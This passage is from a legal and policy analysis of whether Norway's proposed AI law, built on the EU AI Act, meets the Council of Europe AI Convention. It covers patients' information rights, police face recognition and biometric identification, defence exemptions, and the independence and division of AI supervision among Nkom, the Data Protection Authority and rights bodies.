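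This could reduce what the patient can complain about under Article 85. If the Commission limits a duty for medical devices, a failure that would have breached the AI Act may breach only medical-device law. She loses no information rights, because she had none under Articles 26(11) and 86. The overall level of protection may not fall, so she should lose little in substance, but Norway would have to rely more on sector law to meet the Convention.

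### Whether implied rights are enough

The scholars accept that courts could interpret existing Norwegian law to include a right to know about an AI system and the basis for a decision. Their objection that such rights are unclear does not alone show a breach, because each state can choose how to carry out the Convention. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, states can use means such as guidance, circulars and case law, and the Convention is not meant to create new human rights.

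The objection is stronger for information than for complaints, because a person who doesn't know that a hospital used AI has no reason to go to court and ask whether the hospital should have told her. Courts may therefore get few chances to clarify the rule. The Convention's explanatory report warns that people may never learn that an AI system has affected their rights.

The European Commission also thinks older law gives people some protection but not enough, and offers this as a reason for having the AI Act. On its page about the Act, the Commission explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which can make it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job application or a claim for public benefits. This reasoning supports the ministry's view where the Act gives people rights, and the scholars' view where it does not.

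Writing a right into a statute would not make it clear immediately, and the scholars themselves warn that courts may take many years to clarify the AI Act. Guidance might work faster for patients. The health authorities could tell hospitals when the existing duty to inform includes AI.

Guidance on legal duties helps less where no duty exists. If a private landlord uses AI to rank prospective tenants and then chooses one personally, the system is in neither annex and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. Norwegian discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant has no general right to the landlord's reasons and may never suspect there are grounds to complain. Under the Convention, Norway would have to decide whether such systems significantly affect human rights. If they do, it would probably need a new rule.

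The scholars ask the ministry to reassess which duties and rights follow from the Convention, including those on information and effective remedies. They want this to include a review of each sector's laws, which they say may lead to amendments and to new rights for people affected by systems with a significant impact on human rights. The case for that review is stronger than their claim that the Convention requires further changes to Norwegian law, because a review of health law might show that patients need only clearer guidance.

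## Police use of AI and the independence of supervision

Health law may give patients much of what the AI Act does not, but the ministry's plan is harder to carry out for the police. Although the Convention covers every public authority, including the police, the ministry thinks several of the AI Act's rules on policing fall outside the EEA Agreement, so they may not become Norwegian law. If the ministry is right, Norway will have to meet the Convention's requirements for policing mainly through other national law.

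### The rules that may fall outside the EEA Agreement

The ministry lists the following provisions, according to the response from Universitetet i Oslo, which quotes the consultation paper.

| Provision of the AI Act | What it governs |
| --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. |
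| Article 5(1)(g) | Bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits. Police may still categorise biometric data they obtained lawfully. |
| Article 5(1)(h) | Bans live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, by police in public places. The exceptions cover searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes. |
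| Article 5(2)–(6) | Sets conditions for using those exceptions, including an impact assessment, approval by a court or independent authority, and annual reports. Countries may adopt stricter rules. |
| Article 26(10) | Regulates remote biometric identification after the event, for example from recorded video. Police normally need approval beforehand or within 48 hours, and may not search without a target. |

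The ministry would omit these provisions only for law enforcement, so a Norwegian employer would still be barred from using face images to guess which applicants are gay.

The same list appears in recitals 40 and 41 of the AI Act, which explain which rules do not bind Ireland and Denmark, two EU countries with opt-outs in justice policy. The EU used its treaty article on data protection as the legal basis for restricting these police uses, and the article on the internal market for the rest of the Act. The ministry's note on Europalov lists both articles as legal bases.

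This helps the ministry but doesn't settle the matter, because the GDPR also rests on the data protection article and is part of the EEA Agreement. The Oslo scholars accept that rules on the police fall outside the Agreement, but they object that the consultation paper simply asserts that justice and home affairs are not part of EEA co-operation. They want the ministry to work out when the Agreement allows it to narrow the AI Act, and whether doing so would conflict with the principle that EEA rules should apply the same way everywhere.

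They also point out that "law enforcement" is a vague term, and that some administrative agencies probably think they do it too. If a customs officer uses face recognition while investigating both an unpaid duty and a possible smuggling offence, it may be unclear which rules apply.

### Whether Norwegian law already bans the same things

The ministry argues that it does not need to copy the three bans. Articles 102 and 113 of the Constitution and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights require a clear legal basis for intrusive surveillance. The Police Act, the Police Databases Act and the Criminal Procedure Act provide no such basis for profiling people's risk of offending or for live face recognition in public, so the police cannot lawfully do either.

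European case law supports this argument on face recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's privacy by using face recognition to identify and arrest him. The court considered detailed rules and strong safeguards essential, especially when the technology is used live.

Norwegian law is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. The Act lets EU countries choose to allow police to use live face recognition to find a kidnapped child, but Norwegian police have no permission to use it even for that. This protection is less durable, however, because the AI Act's list of exceptions would not limit the Storting if it later authorised live face recognition. The Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights would still limit what it could permit.

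The ministry does not think that using biometric categorisation to sort lawfully obtained material is intrusive enough to need a separate legal basis. It considers the Police Databases Act and the EU directive on data protection in policing sufficient. The AI Act's ban does not cover this kind of sorting, so Norway isn't clearly offering less protection than the EU here, though it is relying on general safeguards rather than a prohibition.

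The scholars agree that Norwegian law largely matches the AI Act's level of protection on these points, but they still want the AI law, the Police Act or a regulation to state the bans, to make the limits clearer. This seems sensible, because a police officer considering a new tool would otherwise have to infer a ban from the absence of permission in three statutes. The ministry is open to applying the AI Act's police rules voluntarily, but the scholars say the draft does not make this clear. They suggest a power to extend the rules by regulation, like the one the draft contains for Svalbard and the continental shelf.

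### What the Convention requires of the police

The ministry concluded that ratification would not oblige Norway to adopt the missing provisions, because the Convention does not require legislation on police AI as specific and detailed as the AI Act. It is probably right on this point, since the Convention leaves each state to decide which uses to ban.

But even if Norway is free to write its own rules, it may have too few of them. The Convention's chapters on remedies and risk management also apply to the police, and the scholars do not report that the ministry compared those chapters with Norwegian police law. A person wrongly identified as a suspect by face recognition has a much stronger claim to safeguards than someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot.

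NIM remarked that the Convention may itself limit police use of AI, but did not say which uses. This is compatible with the ministry's conclusion, because a treaty can restrict what the police do without requiring a detailed statute.

The scholars claim less about policing than about remedies. They think Norway should treat the Convention's principles as guidance for police AI that falls outside the EEA Agreement, but they do not argue that the Convention requires the three bans. They cite a non-binding 2020 resolution by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which urges states to consult the public before the police adopt new AI tools and recommends a register of all AI systems in the public sector.

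### Face recognition on recorded material

The ministry's argument about missing legal authority does not apply to what the police already do with recordings. Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, runs face recognition searches at the request of police districts. On 21 November 2025, the Ministry of Justice and Public Security proposed rules for these searches in the Police Databases Act and its regulations. MojaNorwegia, a news site for Poles in Norway, reported in *Is the Norwegian Right Pushing for a Police State?* that the government did not plan to introduce live face recognition.

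The most detailed account of the proposal comes from a critic, the Communications Control Committee (Kontrollutvalget for kommunikasjonskontroll, 2026), which normally checks how the police use wiretaps, bugging and covert access to computers. The proposal falls outside the committee's usual remit, but the committee replied on 16 January 2026. It welcomed the decision to regulate the practice and to start from the AI Act's level of protection.

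A proposed section 7a would allow the police to use AI to identify people remotely after the event if the police also met the existing conditions in section 7. They would need approval from the prosecuting authority and would have to document every use. The Ministry of Justice asked whether prosecutors within the police or at a higher level should decide. Norway's lowest tier of prosecutors works inside the police districts, so the first option could leave the decision with a lawyer in the organisation running the investigation.

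The committee would prefer that a court decide instead of prosecutors, arguing that prosecutors have an interest in the case and that judges are used to assessing whether a measure is proportionate. If the task stayed with prosecutors, it wanted the decision made at a higher level. The Ministry of Justice had already argued that when the police film someone covertly, a court has reviewed the filming, so there is less need for a second review. The committee replied that permission to collect material does not determine how the police may process it afterwards. This is convincing, because running months of video through face recognition can reveal a person's movements in a way that no single clip does.

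The AI Act does not clearly require court approval. For live identification, Article 5(3) requires approval from a court or an *independent* administrative authority. For recordings, Article 26(10) leaves out the word "independent", although a court must be able to review the decision. The Ministry of Justice can therefore defend its choice under the AI Act. According to the committee, Finland had proposed giving the task to the courts. The Finnish interior ministry has since revised its draft rules on authorisation (Inrikesministeriet, 2026).

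The committee also objected to the scope of the proposal. The Ministry of Justice wanted section 7a to accommodate new technology, so it did not want to restrict the section to particular kinds of biometric data. The committee wanted it to cover only facial images, since that is what the police plan to use. It also wanted the approval requirement in the Act itself, where the police and the public would find it next to the other conditions.

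The committee also objected to how the searches would be handled after approval. It suggested that only specially trained and designated staff should run them, as is already the case for covert access to computers. It questioned whether the police could still follow the rules on deleting and blocking covert video once they had fed it into an AI system with other data. It also wanted suppliers to make their systems open to inspection, because supervision would otherwise depend on trust.

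Even approved uses of remote biometric identification can produce inaccurate matches. In the same consultation, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2026) repeated that it is generally sceptical of the technology, partly because of doubts about its accuracy. In its 2025 response on the AI law, the Ombud said that the technology works less well on minority groups because the data used to develop and test it does not represent the whole population.

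The committee does not mention the Convention, but its objections bear on the procedural safeguards in Article 15. The Convention does not require a judge to approve a search, but court approval would be easier to defend as a safeguard than approval by a prosecutor in the same police district. Riksdagens ombudsmän's *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering*, a Swedish ombudsman's comment on similar plans, notes that Article 26(10) of the AI Act limits each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. That limit works only if whoever approves the searches is willing to refuse requests that go further.

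The ministry responsible for the AI law had supported extra safeguards in line with Article 26(10), and the scholars agreed. But the ministry did not present these safeguards as necessary to meet the Convention.

### National security and defence

The Convention excludes national defence and lets states exclude national security activities that respect human rights law and democratic institutions. According to its explanatory report, ordinary police work remains within scope unless national security interests are at stake. Norway could therefore exclude some counter-terrorism work by PST, its police security service, but not a burglary investigation.

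The AI Act has a similar exemption in Article 2(3), for systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The defence ministry's response, *Svar på høring av forslag til ny lov om kunstig intelligens (KI-loven)* (Forsvarsdepartementet, 2025), includes questions from two agencies about that word. Forsvarsbygg, which manages the armed forces' property, also holds public events at historic fortresses and runs technical systems with both civilian and security purposes. The armed forces' security department asked how long or how widely someone must use a military system for civilian purposes before the AI Act applies.

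Forsvarsbygg wants the AI Act's exemption to depend on a system's purpose rather than on which institution owns it. This approach would also fit the Convention, whose exclusions concern defence matters and security activities but do not cover everything a defence agency does. The defence ministry supported both agencies' comments but did not discuss the Convention. If the AI law's preparatory works clarify only the AI Act's exemption, the Convention's scope may remain unclear for systems with mixed uses.

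### Who would supervise AI

Article 26 of the Convention requires each state to have one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the Convention. These mechanisms must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. If a state has more than one, it must help them co-operate where practicable. It must also promote their co-operation with existing human rights bodies.

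Norway does not need a new regulator to coordinate AI supervision. *Forvaltningsstruktur for KI-forordningen* (2024), a report by DFØ, the government's agency for public management, considered creating one or giving the role to the Data Protection Authority, the Digitalisation Agency or Nkom. According to Eckhoff's *Norges KI-tilsyn*, the government chose Nkom, which will also provide guidance to businesses and consumers.

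Under the ministry's proposal, authorities that already supervise products such as lifts and medical devices would also supervise the AI in them. The Financial Supervisory Authority would cover financial institutions. The Data Protection Authority would be responsible for law enforcement, migration, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems in those fields. Nkom would supervise the remaining areas in Annex III, such as education, employment and public benefits.

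Nkom broadly accepted this but doubted that many separate authorities could each build the legal and technical expertise the AI Act requires. They might compete for the same specialists. Nkom suggested gathering somewhat more of the expertise in its own organization, especially at the start, and warned that coordination would be difficult if sector authorities lacked capacity. In *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, Juristforbundet, an association of more than 24,000 lawyers and law students, supported Nkom's role but was unsure whether it could handle all its tasks. Juristforbundet noted that the trade union Parat would prefer a dedicated "algorithm authority".

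These doubts matter because Article 26 of the Convention requires supervisors to have expertise and resources as well as independence. Supervision would also have a gap, because Nkom's job is to enforce the AI Act, while the mechanism required by Article 26 must oversee compliance with the Convention. A private landlord's tool for ranking tenants, for example, may fall largely outside Nkom's remit, although the data protection and equality authorities could examine parts of the problem.

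### What the rights bodies could do

Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a role in supervising high-risk systems. In the version the Norwegian respondents commented on, these bodies could demand documentation they needed for their work. If the documentation was not enough to establish a breach, they could ask the market supervisor to organise technical testing. This is the closest the AI Act comes to the Convention's requirement of co-operation with human rights bodies.

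The ministry named several possible bodies, including the Norwegian Human Rights Institution (NIM), the Parliamentary Ombud, the Labour Inspection Authority and the Ombudsperson for Children. It left out the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (LDO), which assumed this was an oversight and asked for a public list that included it. Nearly all EU countries list equality bodies with similar mandates, and LDO already has a statutory right to information. The Norwegian Consumer Council supported LDO's inclusion and wanted the ministry to publish a formal list quickly.

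NIM saw no need for a separate clause because incorporating the AI Act would bring in Article 77. It said its statute already gives it comparable access to information from public bodies. However, that statute bars it from examining individual cases, so it could not replace the Ombud in investigating whether a particular recruitment system discriminates.

### How independent Nkom should be

Norwegian ministries can normally instruct the agencies under them. The ministry thinks Article 70(1) of the AI Act, which requires supervisors to act independently and impartially, is enough to protect Nkom's independence once the article becomes Norwegian law. It also proposes that no ministry should hear appeals against supervisors' decisions. Nkom agreed on both points. Juristforbundet agreed too, provided that an independent body hears appeals and the supervisor has enough money and expertise to work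 independently in practice.

Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet wants the law to bar ministries from instructing Nkom on AI cases. It is particularly concerned about cases where the state uses a high-risk system. Forbrukerrådet wants a fully independent supervisor even if the AI Act does not require one, partly so that foreign governments have no reason to suspect political motives when Norway acts against their companies.

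The Ombud's best evidence comes from the ministry's proposal for a separate law on digital services. In that consultation paper, the ministry said that supervisors' independence had to appear directly in statute, and proposed barring instructions on both individual cases and professional work. The two proposals differ for a legal reason, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires "complete independence" and the AI Act uses weaker language. The Convention's wording is closer to the AI Act's, so it would be hard to argue that Article 26 of the Convention requires the Ombud's clause. The clause would, however, remove doubt about whether a minister could tell Nkom to drop a case against a government agency.

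The Ombud and Forbrukerrådet also want Nkom to be able to take important cases to court if the appeals body overrules it. A company that loses an appeal could sue, but without this power Nkom would normally have to accept the appeals body's decision. A wrong interpretation in a company's favour might then stand for years. The Storting's justice committee has asked the government to consider giving independent supervisors this right.

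None of these respondents bases its argument about independence on the Convention. The Ombud supports ratification and Juristforbundet recommends joining, but on this question both argue from the AI Act and Norwegian administrative law. Universitetet i Oslo's signatories, who invoke the Convention most forcefully on remedies, see no obvious problem with the proposed division of work, but note that Luxembourg put more weight on independence by choosing its data protection authority.

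Norway would do the same for the police, whose proposed supervisor is the Data Protection Authority. Ministers cannot instruct that authority in individual cases. Nkom supported this arrangement on the assumption that the relevant parts of Annex III belong in the EEA Agreement. If they do not, the authority can still demand information under the Police Databases Act, but it may have fewer AI-specific duties to enforce. The Ministry of Justice was unsure whether the police should have to report their use of face recognition to the authority.
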